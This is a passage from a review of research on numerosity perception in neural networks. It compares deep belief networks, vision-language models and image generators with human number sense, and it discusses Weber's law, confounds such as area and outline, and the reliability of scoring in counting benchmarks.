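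The three coefficients define an arrow whose direction shows what the observer relies on. If the observer uses only number, the arrow lies along the number axis. Total outline is harder to rule out than total area because its arrow is closer to that axis. For dots of equal size, total outline is proportional to number^(3/4) × Size^(1/4), which puts its arrow 18.4 degrees from the number axis, compared with 45 degrees for total area.

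Testolin and colleagues showed 40 students 300 pairs of displays for a quarter of a second each. On average, the students chose the display with more dots 83% of the time. Number influenced their choices by far the most, but all but five students were also biased by Size or Spacing. The 144 networks were *deep belief networks*, generative models that learned to reproduce their training pictures without labels. The researchers then trained a linear readout to choose the display with more dots. They tested each network after one pass through the training pictures and again after 200 passes.

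| Observer | Angle to number | Angle to total outline |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Early in training, the networks' choices followed outline more closely than number. After 200 passes, they followed number more closely than people's choices did. Some reliance on number was expected because the readout learned from labels identifying the larger number. But the readout was trained the same way at both stages, so the change came from what the networks had learned without labels. Similarly, adults rely on number more than four-year-olds do.

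Testolin and colleagues also tested the best-performing type of network without the readout. They measured how much its activity differed between each pair of 27 kinds of display, and correlated these differences with differences in number, outline and convex hull. After one pass, convex hull had the highest correlation, at 0.69, followed by outline at 0.52 and number at 0.51. After 200 passes, number and outline tied at 0.33, and convex hull was at 0.30. By this measure, the trained network's activity did not favour number over outline, and the readout was what picked number out. Testolin and colleagues conclude that number is a prominent part of what the network encodes, but not that the network has a system dedicated to it.

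### Number inside a model but absent from its answer

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, applied similar controls to seven open vision-language models. Their benchmark, NumerosityVLM, has 10,800 computer-generated pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies, human figures or simpler shapes. The models had to choose the number from a list of twelve, so random guessing would be correct about 8% of the time. Four models averaged 78% accuracy, and the other three averaged 21%.

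| Condition | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of fixed size in random places | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Total area the same for every number | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Perimeter of the convex hull roughly the same for every number | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Plain silhouettes instead of detailed objects | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

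The models did better when the total area was fixed. This is evidence that they did not judge number by total area, because removing that clue should have made them worse. To keep the total area constant, the program drew objects larger when there were fewer of them, up to about 500 by 500 pixels for a single object, compared with 50 by 50 in the first condition. Larger objects may be easier to count, which could explain the improvement. The size of each object was also a perfect clue to number in this condition, although the models were not trained on these pictures and so could not have learned the connection from them.

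The errors don't follow Weber's law. Above 4, neighbouring options mostly differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, so an observer whose accuracy depended only on the ratio between numbers should do about equally well throughout that range. The stronger models' accuracy fell from 86% for numbers from 5 to 20 to 52% for larger ones, and their average relative error rose from 4% to 17%. Every model underestimated numbers above 50.

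Fu and colleagues then trained a linear readout to decode number from each layer of the models. It could do so from the early layers of the image encoder in both weak and strong models. In the weak models, decoding got worse in the later layers of the language model, just before the answer. The researchers therefore associate the differences in counting with the step from internal activity to words rather than with vision, though they describe this evidence as correlational.

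Another problem is that the readouts could have decoded total coloured area instead of number. They were trained on the coloured dots, which were all the same size, so area rose in exact proportion to number. Fu and colleagues also averaged activity over the whole picture, which is well suited to decoding area. The loss in the later layers still shows that whatever the readouts found early on was no longer available near the output. But showing that this was number requires another test, such as applying the same readouts, without retraining, to the pictures with constant total area.

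### Networks without training

If a network acquires its number sense by learning, a network with random connections should not have one. Nasr and colleagues began with a network trained to classify photographs, never with numbers as labels. Of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer, they classed 3,601 (9.6%) as *number-selective* because their responses varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) and showed no significant effect of the picture set, alone or in combination with number. The response curves of these units looked much like those of neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex.

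Zhang and Wu argued that this result came from testing too few pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used seven for each combination of number and picture set. With 20 pictures, about 2% of the units counted as number-selective, and with 80, none did. When tested with the original seven, an untrained network had 12.8% number-selective units, more than the trained one, and produced similar monkey-like curves. Kim and colleagues (2021) later reported number-selective units in untrained networks as well.

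Part of the problem is that the second half of the test treats a nonsignificant effect as proof of no effect. A unit can easily pass when there are few pictures because a real influence of dot size or density goes undetected, then fail when there are more pictures because even a slight influence becomes significant. The drop to zero therefore shows that the picture set had some effect on every unit, but not that the network had no information about number. If units responded at random, about 1% of them, or roughly 370, would pass, so the 3,601 units were responding to number or to something that varied with it.

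Units can pass the test, though. When Zhang and Wu trained the same type of network to name the number of objects, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. But passing on one family of pictures did not mean that the network could recognise number in others. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% on pictures whose objects varied 50% more in size.

The resemblance to monkey neurons is also weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers grouped the units by the number that produced their strongest response, then averaged the response curves in each group. The average of curves that all peak at 6 will also peak at 6, however the units otherwise respond, so only the width and shape of the curves could distinguish a good model of the neurons from a bad one.

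### When number and proportion conflict

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training improves number sense, but that the usual tests are too easy to show it. They compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. On the task of choosing the display with more dots, a linear readout scored 84.5% with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one.

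The researchers then adapted a task used with children. Each display contained black and white dots, and the readout had to choose the one with the higher *proportion* of white. In conflict trials, the display with the higher proportion had fewer white dots, such as two out of three against four out of eight. Young children perform near chance on such problems, and older children do better. On conflict trials, the untrained network scored 49.9% and the trained one 60.6%.

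The untrained network scored 76.9% when count and proportion agreed, so its score of 49.9% does not show that it was only guessing. A readout that used only the count of white dots would be right on every trial where the two agreed and wrong on every conflict trial. The untrained network's results lie between that pattern and pure guessing, so its readout probably responded to both quantities and could not separate them.

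The task measures whether count interferes with judgments of proportion, so it is not a harder version of the number task. Cho and colleagues also ran a harder number task, with displays that differed by a single dot. Training raised AlexNet's score from 58.4% to 68.1% when number and proportion conflicted, and from 57.4% to 71.3% when they agreed. Training therefore helped with number itself once the comparisons were difficult enough.

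The small benefit from training in the easy task also depends on the type of network. The table gives results for five of the twelve types Cho and colleagues tested. The number comparisons here use the activity of a whole layer, whereas the AlexNet scores of 84.5% and 85.4% came from 256 selected units.

| Network | Number, untrained | Number, trained | Proportion in conflict trials, untrained | Proportion in conflict trials, trained |
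|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.2% | 95.8% | 49.9% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 96.2% | 49.9% | 82.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 55.0% | 78.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.8% | 98.4% | 61.9% | 95.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.9% | 96.0% | 37.5% | 92.5% |

Without training, EfficientNet could hardly compare numbers, while DenseNet did slightly better than it did after training. Whether an untrained network has a number sense therefore depends on its design. Training improved the conflict score in all twelve types of network, although Cho and colleagues tested only one network of most types.

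To explain the improvement, they examined how the networks' activity changes with number and with proportion. They averaged the activity for each number over all proportions and found the main directions in which these averages differed, then did the same for proportion. The larger the smallest angle between the two sets of directions, the more separately the network encodes number and proportion. In AlexNet, training increased this angle from 5.8 to 31.6 degrees. They also measured *overlap*, which ranges from 0, when different combinations of number and proportion produce clearly distinct activity, to 1, when their activity is indistinguishable. Training reduced it from 0.28 to 0.08. The angle grew and the overlap fell in all twelve types of network.

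If an experimenter removes the directions for proportion from AlexNet's activity, the share of variation left along its main number direction is the squared sine of the angle between that direction and the removed ones. That share is 1% at 5.8 degrees and 27% at 31.6 degrees.

Cho and colleagues also altered the geometry directly in trained networks. Changing the angle by up to 15 degrees hardly affected how well a new readout could decode number and proportion. But with a larger angle, removing one quantity did less damage to decoding the other. Increasing the overlap made decoding worse and increased this damage. Codes can therefore depend heavily on each other and still be decoded accurately, which matters for every experiment that relies on readouts.

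These interventions show less about how the networks work, because the researchers edited recorded activity and trained new readouts on it, and the networks never used the edited activity to classify a picture. Some of the results also follow from the geometry, since spreading out the activity for each combination necessarily makes the combinations harder to tell apart.

Learning from photographs was not necessary. Training AlexNet without labels on computer-generated abstract patterns produced an angle of 58.3 degrees, larger than training on photographs did. Training on photographs with randomly shuffled labels reduced the angle to 1.8 degrees. A network trained on visual noise was an exception, scoring 72.5% in conflict trials despite an angle of only 1.6 degrees. However, it scored 52.3% when count and proportion agreed, so it had not learned to judge proportion well. Experimenters need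 to report both kinds of trial, since a bias towards the display with fewer white dots would by itself raise the conflict score.

All these systems recognise pictures or answer questions about them, except the deep belief networks of Testolin and colleagues. None of the experiments had a network draw a given number of dots, so they provide only indirect evidence about image generators.

### Different processes with the same errors

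Even a model that tracks number and nothing else could do so in several ways, and its errors may not reveal which. The two accounts of Weber's law given earlier, an evenly spaced scale with proportional noise and a logarithmic scale with constant noise, are an example. For two numbers with the ratio r, the predicted probabilities of a correct comparison are

P(even scale) = Φ( (r − 1) / (w√(1 + r²)) ) and P(logarithmic scale) = Φ( ln r / (w√2) ).

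Both depend only on the ratio, and they are almost identical for small differences, because adding a small amount d to n raises its logarithm by about d/n. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for w = 0.22.

| Ratio | Even scale, proportional noise | Logarithmic scale, constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 1.2 | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| 1.5 | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 98.7% |

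The largest difference is 0.8 percentage points, which would take thousands of trials to detect. In practice, researchers estimate w separately for each account, which shrinks the difference further.

When total area is constant, the total length of the outlines grows with the square root of number, so its logarithm is half the logarithm of number plus a constant. An observer who tracks outline length on a logarithmic scale with noise of 0.11 therefore gives the same pattern of answers as one who tracks number with noise of 0.22. The first observer's curve would look human and obey Weber's law even though that observer has no sense of number.

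Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, draw a stronger conclusion from curves of this kind, which they take as evidence of a human-like "mental number line". They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on photographs and tested it on pictures of one to nine items. During training, the network increasingly showed three effects known from people, who compare two numbers faster when they are further apart, smaller or in a larger ratio. But the human effects are differences in response time, and ResNet-50 performs the same number of steps for every picture, so the comparison depends on an assumption about how activity in the network corresponds to time in people. Some of the pictures also had the same total area for every number, so nine equal dots had three times as much outline as one. Because of such confounds, Wang and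 Varma used six picture sets with different controls.

Errors can also have different sources in people and networks. A person may answer differently when the same display appears twice, but a trained classifier such as ResNet-50 produces the same activity every time. Its errors therefore come from differences between pictures with the same number of dots, such as how crowded they are. In another task, people and networks responded alike to changes in the pictures. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* raises the possibility that this similarity comes from the stimulus itself rather than from a shared mechanism.

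The pattern does exclude some processes, because not all of them lead to Weber's law. In *Quantum spin models for numerosity perception*, Yago Malo, Cicchini and colleagues (2023) point out that simple counters with random errors do not obey it. If each item adds its own independent error, the variance of the total is proportional to the number of items, and the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of that number. Going from 10 items to 90 would then triple the standard deviation, whereas Weber's law requires it to grow ninefold.

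Yago Malo and colleagues did obtain Weber's law from a system very unlike the networks above, a small set of interconnected on-off units that obey equations from quantum physics. They use these equations as a mathematical tool and do not claim that the brain relies on quantum effects. Each item briefly disturbs one unit, and the number of disturbances affects the frequencies at which the units then oscillate. All units are connected to one another, and the connections are fixed in advance, without training. A system of seven units can distinguish at most three items, and the researchers had to prepare a template of the frequencies for each number. Still, the result shows that this pattern of errors requires neither learning nor many layers.

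### Do people obey Weber's law?

A model can match people's errors only if those errors follow a known pattern, and the pattern seems to change with the task. Testolin and McClelland re-examined an experiment in which people estimated 10 to 80 dots in steps of ten. Under Weber's law, the spread of the estimates should be a constant share of their average, but it was 28% for 30 dots, 24% for 50 and 11% for 80. People could not answer below 10 or above 80, which reduces the spread near both ends, but a simulation with these limits and a constant share still could not reproduce the results.

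The only models that fitted acceptably assumed that people switch from number to density when displays become crowded. If so, even people do not track number throughout the range. However, density may not have risen with number in all the displays, so this explanation may not apply to the whole experiment.

Testolin and McClelland describe such departures by letting the spread grow as a power of the average. An exponent of 1 corresponds to Weber's law and 0.5 to the counter with independent errors. For a 1974 experiment in which people compared dot patterns, the best exponent was 0.85. Another study, with 10 to 400 dots, had found 0.75 and 0.71 for its two participants. An experiment in which rats had to press a lever a set number of times has long been a textbook example of Weber's law, but the exponents for two rats were 0.48 and 0.55. Other experiments have found that the spread is a constant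 share of the average, so Testolin and McClelland conclude that the pattern depends on the task and the stimuli.

Whether a model obeys Weber's law exactly therefore does not show whether it is human-like. Estimating the exponent for people and models on the same displays would be a better comparison than checking whether both roughly follow the law.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

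Researchers can test which variable a model tracks by training a readout on one set of pictures and applying it unchanged to another in which a rival cue's relationship to number is reversed. Cho and colleagues did this for total dot area. They trained a number readout on their original displays and tested it on new ones in which area rose with number, was balanced across numbers or fell with number. In all three cases, the readout was more accurate for trained networks than for untrained ones. The same test with total outline would be more informative, because outline closely follows number.

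Another way is to build a rival model. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* recommends designing a network to show the effect of the mechanism in question as clearly as possible, as one group did by restricting a network to small patches of each picture. Here, a useful rival would be a network that can only sum outlines. If its errors match people's as closely as an unrestricted network's do, the unrestricted network's match is not evidence that it tracks number.

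To tell the possible processes apart, researchers need measurements that would differ between them. Testing a wide range of numbers distinguishes noise that grows in proportion to the number from noise that grows with its square root, and repeating the same picture shows whether errors come from internal noise or from the pictures. Neither measurement can distinguish an evenly spaced scale with proportional noise from a logarithmic scale with constant noise. In a network, researchers can also record how far apart the codes for different numbers are and how much each code varies. For the strong models in NumerosityVLM, a logarithmic curve fitted the language model's codes for written numbers much better than a straight line did (average R² of 0.95 against 0.73). But the spacing of these codes does not show how the model encodes a picture of dots, or whether it uses that encoding to answer.

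Only an intervention like the one proposed earlier for the β-VAE can show whether the model uses its code for number. In a model that answers questions, the experimenter would shift the activity along the direction that carries number, hold it fixed along the directions for area and outline, and check whether the answer changes by the expected amount.

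## Whether the measurement is reliable: scoring, random seeds and settings

Even with perfectly controlled stimuli, a test can give a wrong result, because the person or program that scores the pictures can make mistakes. Suppose an image generator always draws the requested number of dots, but the program that counts them has a 5% chance of missing each dot, independently of the others. It will count 7 dots correctly 70% of the time (0.95⁷), but 20 dots only 36% of the time. A perfect generator would then seem to make more errors as the number grows, much as people do. Scoring errors can also hide a model's mistakes. If the model draws eight dots instead of seven and two of them touch, a program that counts separate blobs returns seven.

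### People, pixel rules and object counters

Human judgment is the usual standard, but people often disagree when a picture is crowded or badly drawn. For *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), two people counted the objects in each of 1,520 generated pictures. Their first counts matched exactly for 74% of pictures with prompts for 2 to 8 objects and 52% with prompts for 12 to 30. A third count settled the differences.

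Agreement was higher when people could reject a picture as uncountable. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts for two to six items, such as chairs or the drawers of a dresser. Two annotators checked a sample of 280 pictures and gave the same number for 98% of those they both accepted. They disagreed about whether to accept 6% of all the pictures in the sample and 14% of those showing traffic lights. Both annotators helped write the paper, so people who know the task less well might agree less.

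The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025), five graduate students checked four images per prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one image was correct. If each image independently has a 30% chance of being correct, this rule gives a success rate of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

Pixel rules are consistent, but they assume that a picture looks roughly as expected. Zhao and colleagues calculated a disc's radius from the number of coloured pixels and its location from their average position. If a model drew two small discs, these rules would return one larger radius and a location between the two. Sethi and colleagues found that their usual method for separating objects from the background failed on textured backgrounds, so they switched to a rule based on colour saturation. In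 their test of shape and count, the program could split touching objects before counting them but not before judging their shape, so three correctly drawn circles that touched could pass the count test and fail the shape test.

Object detectors are networks that mark each object they find and assign it a confidence value. With a threshold of 0.5, a detection at 0.51 counts as an object and one at 0.49 is ignored. Detectors also miss objects in crowded pictures. In *ABACUS* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, one detector's agreement with human counts fell to zero when pictures contained more than ten objects.

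Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, combined three detectors and found that using any one of them alone changed the overall score by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also lowered the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 as the requested number rose from three to ten. The lower threshold finds more objects in crowded pictures, but they acknowledge that it makes the count depend on the number requested. Human counts could not serve as a reliable check for the largest numbers, because agreement among three annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.82 for 1 to 25 objects to 0.33 for 76 to 100.

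The choice of counter can even change which generator looks better. *D2D* (2025) gives these scores for the same 50 prompts.

| Counted by | SDXL | SDXL-Turbo | Counting Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| YOLOv9 (detector) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| CountGD (counting network) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

People scored SDXL-Turbo twice as high as Counting Guidance, while CountGD scored Counting Guidance slightly higher than SDXL-Turbo. The sample is too small to rank the counters, but CountGD's score for Counting Guidance is double the score people gave it.

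Vision-language models can count things for which no ready-made detector exists, such as the leaflets of a clover, but their answers depend on the instructions. For example, a model correctly counted six drawers on a generated dresser when asked only to count, but rejected the picture when it was also allowed to mark pictures as invalid. Overall scores can hide such errors. If people pass 50 of 100 pictures and the model passes the other 50, both scores are 50% even though they disagree on every picture.

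In the tests by Li and colleagues, every combination of scoring model and instructions understated the gap that people found between two image generators by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. When the researchers added a third generator, all four scoring methods they tried ranked it and one of the others in the opposite order from people. A stronger scoring model, GPT-5.5, did not solve the problem, giving the right number for only about 60% of the countable clovers.

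### The three-digit test of 2018

Zhao and colleagues used a trained classifier to read the three handwritten digits in each generated picture. The classifier was more than 95% accurate on 500 generated samples that people had judged. If that figure refers to single digits and the errors are independent, the classifier reads all three digits correctly in at least about 86% of pictures (0.95³). It then misreads at least one digit in up to about 14% of pictures, and a misread picture can look like a new combination. If the figure refers to whole pictures, the classifier misreads fewer than 5% of them.

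The threshold described earlier, a tenth of each training combination's share, protects against some of these errors. With 160 training numbers, the threshold is about 0.06% of the output.

Classifier errors rarely reach 10% if they are evenly spread. Suppose the classifier misreads 5% of digits and is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong ones. It then reads 143 as 193 with a probability of 0.95² × 0.05/9, or 0.5%. For false 193s to reach 10%, there would have to be about 20 training numbers that differ from 193 in exactly one digit. Only 27 such numbers exist, and a random training set of 160 numbers contains about four of them.

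The threshold protects much less against a single frequent confusion. If the classifier reads 15% of fours as nines and misreads about 4% of the other digits, its average accuracy is still 95%. But it reads 143 as 193 about 14% of the time, often enough for 193 to pass the threshold through this error alone. A random set of 160 numbers contains about 48 fours, so this confusion would add about 40 false combinations and lower precision from 100% to about 80%.

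The same classifier confusion would lower precision about as much with 10 training numbers as with larger sets, yet the models appeared to memorize such small sets almost exactly. If the confusion is fixed, it therefore cannot explain why new combinations appeared only with larger sets. It could contribute if models trained on larger sets produced less legible digits.

The threshold can also exclude new combinations from the count. If a model trained on 160 numbers spread half its output evenly over the 840 missing ones, each would fall just below the 0.0625% threshold, and precision would still be 100%. With 10 training numbers, the threshold is 1%, so new numbers spread evenly over more than 100 possibilities could never count. The finding that models produce new combinations after training on larger sets is therefore more secure than the finding that they memorize small sets almost exactly.

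### More images or more trained models

"Random seed" can refer to a sampling seed, which sets the starting noise for one image, or a training seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Generating more images lets researchers measure one trained network's behavior more precisely, but they have to train the network again with different training seeds to find out what the learning algorithm tends to produce.

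If researchers train K networks and generate n independent images from each, the variance of the average result is

σ²_run / K + σ²_image / (K × n),

where σ_run is the standard deviation between trained networks and σ_image is the standard deviation between images from the same network. Increasing n shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from individual images.

In the rotation experiment by Sethi and colleagues, accuracy varied much more between trained networks than image sampling would explain. They generated 20 images at each of 89 angles outside the training range, or 1,780 images per network. At the average accuracy of 68%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but accuracy across the ten trained networks had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Generating more images from one network would not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences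 between networks. With ten networks, the standard error of the average is about 9 points, and reducing it to 3 would take more than 90 networks.

An average over three runs can hide a complete failure. Accuracies of 80%, 80% and 0% average 53%, but so could three mediocre results, so researchers should report each run separately. In the counting experiment, the average of 52.5% included a run that failed on every new number except zero.

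Three successful runs also give little reassurance. If an algorithm fails in half of its training runs, three runs will all succeed one time in eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes rule out only failure rates above 63%, and ten successes rule out rates above 26%. Three of the ten rotation runs collapsed, so the 95% interval for the true collapse rate is 11% to 60%.

### Prompts, sampling settings and resolution

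The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. In the number comparisons described earlier, a different prompt format raised accuracy from 50% to between 75% and 84%. Some models also favour certain answers, such as "yes". If a test only asks "Are there exactly seven dots?" about pictures with seven dots, a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. Li and colleagues addressed this in some of their tests by asking about every candidate number and requiring exactly one "yes".

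Many image generators have a *guidance* setting. At each denoising step, the program estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and the setting controls how much it exaggerates the difference. Sethi and colleagues varied this setting in a small diffusion model that drew circles. Moderate guidance, up to a scale of 4, increased the radius of the largest circle the model could draw from 22 to 24 pixels. At a scale of 10 or more, accuracy outside the training range fell below 10%. The trained network was the same throughout, so testing at only one setting could be misleading about what it had learned.

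Resolution can matter as much. If a vision-language model shrinks a picture from 2,000 pixels across to 500, a dot's radius falls from 4 pixels to 1. A wrong count may then reflect lost detail rather than a poor sense of number. In image generators, the effect of resolution depends on the property being tested. When Sethi and colleagues doubled the width and height of their training pictures, accuracy on sizes outside the training range hardly changed, but accuracy on numbers seen in training fell from 54.7% to 36.4%.

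Commercial systems can also change without notice. Wadhwa and colleagues collected pictures from five of them between January 2025 and July 2026, so their results apply to the versions available when each picture was collected.

Familiar test pictures, such as the famous illusions mentioned at the start, are also a risk because they may be in the training data, whereas a new random scatter of dots is very unlikely to be. Researchers can test a well-known picture alongside altered versions for which the textbook answer is wrong.

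### Comparing a model with people

Comparing a model with people also requires an assumption about which measurement of the model corresponds to which human response. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call this a *linking hypothesis* and recommend four stages: adapt the human task, state the linking hypothesis, compare the results, and repeat the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same model.

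Shah and colleagues give the example of a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing figure in a grid. Earlier researchers replaced the figures with digits so that a language model could read the puzzle. An experimenter can record the model's choice, compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, or check whether its internal activity reflects the relations in the grid. These measures may disagree, so Shah and colleagues advise using several. They also advise keeping the conditions that separate rival theories. If a text version of a dot task listed only the number of dots, it would remove the conflicts between number and area, and the experimenter could no longer tell which one the model tracks.

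A model can reproduce the direction of a human effect and still behave differently from people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models on 13 tasks. In one task, participants report whether each item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Both people and models reported a match more often for misleading near-matches, called lures, than for control items. But the models also gave far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that did not match, so the difference between lures and controls alone would have made them seem more human-like than they were.

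Researchers need human data for such comparisons, because people may not give the official answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks. On average, people's answers matched the benchmarks' labels 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would differ from people's answers more than half the time.

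People's agreement with one another also sets a realistic upper limit for a model. *CogGym* (2026) estimates this limit by comparing one half of the human participants with the other. For experiments with images, the limit was an R² of 0.95, and the best model reached 0.58.

A test can also measure different things in people and models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls for evidence that a test measures the same property in both groups (*measurement invariance*) before researchers interpret a difference in scores. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris (2025) recommends methods from research on animals, since tests designed for people can make an AI system seem more or less capable than it is. The bees that solved a number task using other quantities are an example of the problem.

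### Checks for a sound probe

Five kinds of check address most of these problems:

1. **Test the scorer on generated images.** A rule that works on correctly drawn pictures may fail on malformed ones. People should score a sample from every model in the comparison. Li and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on individual pictures, the number of rejected pictures and whether the scorer tends to count too high or too low.

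2. **Use positive and negative controls.** A positive control is a case in which the model should succeed, such as a combination from its training set. Sethi and colleagues normally tested a running average of each network's weights, but in their shortest runs that average still contained too much of the random starting weights. It reduced accuracy on the training combinations from 100% to below 16%, so they used the final weights for those tests. For a negative control, they randomly shuffled the requests across the finished images and scored them again. One pretrained image generator had drawn 31.7% of circles at an acceptable size, but this was not above the chance level from shuffling. If the six requested sizes were evenly spaced, a generator that always drew a circle half the width of the picture would pass two requests out of six, or 33%.

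3. **Repeat the training.** Researchers should vary the choice of training examples as well as the training seed. Sethi and colleagues drew five random sets containing half of the possible combinations of colour and shape. Accuracy on the missing combinations was 100% for four sets and 87.5% for the fifth. With one fixed set, three training seeds gave results from 68.8% to 100%.

4. **Use new stimuli.** The new pictures should keep the property under test and change the others. When Sethi and colleagues trained the model on textured pictures instead of plain ones, accuracy outside the training range fell from 77% to 57% for size but rose from 66% to 86% for rotation, although the rise was within the variation between runs.

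5. **Intervene on the proposed cause.** If an explanation is right, changing the cause should change the result in the predicted direction. Bradley did this by restricting diffusion models to nearby pixels and requests, after which models that had failed to draw extra objects succeeded.

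## Whether results from dots and shapes predict large image generators

Sceptics doubt that experiments with dots and discs can predict how a large image generator behaves. This is the question of transfer.

Researchers have to state their prediction before they test the large model, because otherwise they can usually find a simple experiment that fits the result. For example, the small diffusion model of Sethi and colleagues drew two to seven dots perfectly on a grid but often drew the wrong number of larger circles in random places. Someone can cite whichever of these results matches how often a commercial generator draws the right number of objects, and call it the prediction.

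Predictions also differ in how easily they could fail. Someone who had never seen a dot experiment might predict the qualitative pattern that errors will grow with the number of objects. A prediction that a model asked for six objects will draw between four and nine is numerical and could be wrong in many ways.

None of the studies below recorded a prediction from a small trained model and then tested it on a large one. Most evidence about transfer therefore comes from comparing small and large models' results afterwards, which makes agreement less convincing.

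### Naming and drawing one to ten objects

In *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (PLoS One, 2025), Testolin, Hou and Zorzi gave large models two tasks from research on children. In the naming task, they asked seven vision-language models how many items were in pictures of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art shapes. In the production task, they asked five image generators for pictures of one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots, with 100 pictures for each number and type. They counted the items in the generated pictures with an object detector they had tuned on 4,000 hand-counted pictures.

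Naming accuracy ranged from 28% for ViLT, a small early model, to 89% for Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters. Production was harder.

| Image generator | Exactly right | Counting level |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 44% | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 41% | 3 |
| DALL-E 2 | 34% | 2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32% | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 28% | 1 |

The counting level comes from developmental psychology. A child or model at level 3 produces three objects in at least 67% of trials that ask for three and in fewer than half of trials that ask for another number.

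Testolin, Hou and Zorzi's suggestion that these systems cannot count at all is too strong for the naming task. They base it on the fact that no model got past level 4 in either task, but the levels they list stop at four. *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2024), an earlier version of the study, placed GPT-4V at level 6 with the same accuracy of 74%. Qwen's overall accuracy of 89% also means that it correctly named the number of objects in at least 82% of the pictures with five to ten objects. A person who estimates without counting, with a Weber fraction of 0.15, would be exactly right about 36% of the time in that range.

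The researchers also compared each model's errors with those of a simulated person, an ideal observer who makes no errors up to four and follows Weber's law above that. The image generators' correlations with this observer were between 0.77 and 0.91. But a model that never made a mistake would correlate with it at about 0.8, because both would mostly answer at or near the right number. The correlations therefore show that the generators' output was roughly right, but they are weak evidence of a human-like process.

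### Dots and butterflies

People judge the number of apples, butterflies and dots in much the same way, whereas the five generators' biases depended on the object. None systematically drew too many or too few dots, but four drew too many butterflies. When asked to draw people, two drew too few and one drew too many. An experimenter who tested only with dots would have predicted no bias, which would have been wrong about butterflies for four of the five generators.

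Prompt wording may contribute to this difference, because the researchers asked for "filled dots in white background" but for "an image with" apples or butterflies. The strength of the effect also depended on the procedure. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the lowest correlation between the error patterns for two object types was 0.81 in the 2024 version and 0.43 in the 2025 version, after the researchers had replaced hand counts with the detector and changed some prompts.

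The two versions also differ on DALL-E 3, whose accuracy fell from 47.7% to 32%. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi suspect that OpenAI reduced the computing power behind the service. The new procedure probably caused part of the fall, because accuracy also fell from 33.3% to 28% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available model whose weights do not change. In 2024, DALL-E 3 followed Weber's law for all four object types, more closely than any other system in the study. We would expect this sort of pattern from dot experiments, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL-E 2 showed it for only some types.

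### Training large generators on simple pictures

Researchers don't know what is in the training data of most large generators. They can get around part of this problem by taking a pretrained generator and training it further on pictures of their own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, did this to find out whether larger models and more data would solve the counting problem. (Their study is unrelated to the 2018 experiments by Zhao, Ren and colleagues.)

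Their training pictures contained 1 to 50 identical line drawings, mostly of animals, in random places on a grey background. The captions gave the correct number, and every number was equally common. The researchers trained three generators, with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 of these pictures. They then asked for pictures of 1 to 50 rabbits, which had not appeared in training. They scored the output with a counting network that was 99.8% accurate on correctly composed pictures of rabbits.

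No model drew the exact number in more than 23% of its pictures. The table gives the average error in number of objects.

| Training pictures | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) | FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 500,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

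The first thousand pictures reduced the error by about 70%, and the next 499,000 barely reduced it further. So the generators learned something about number from simple pictures, but remained far from exact counting.

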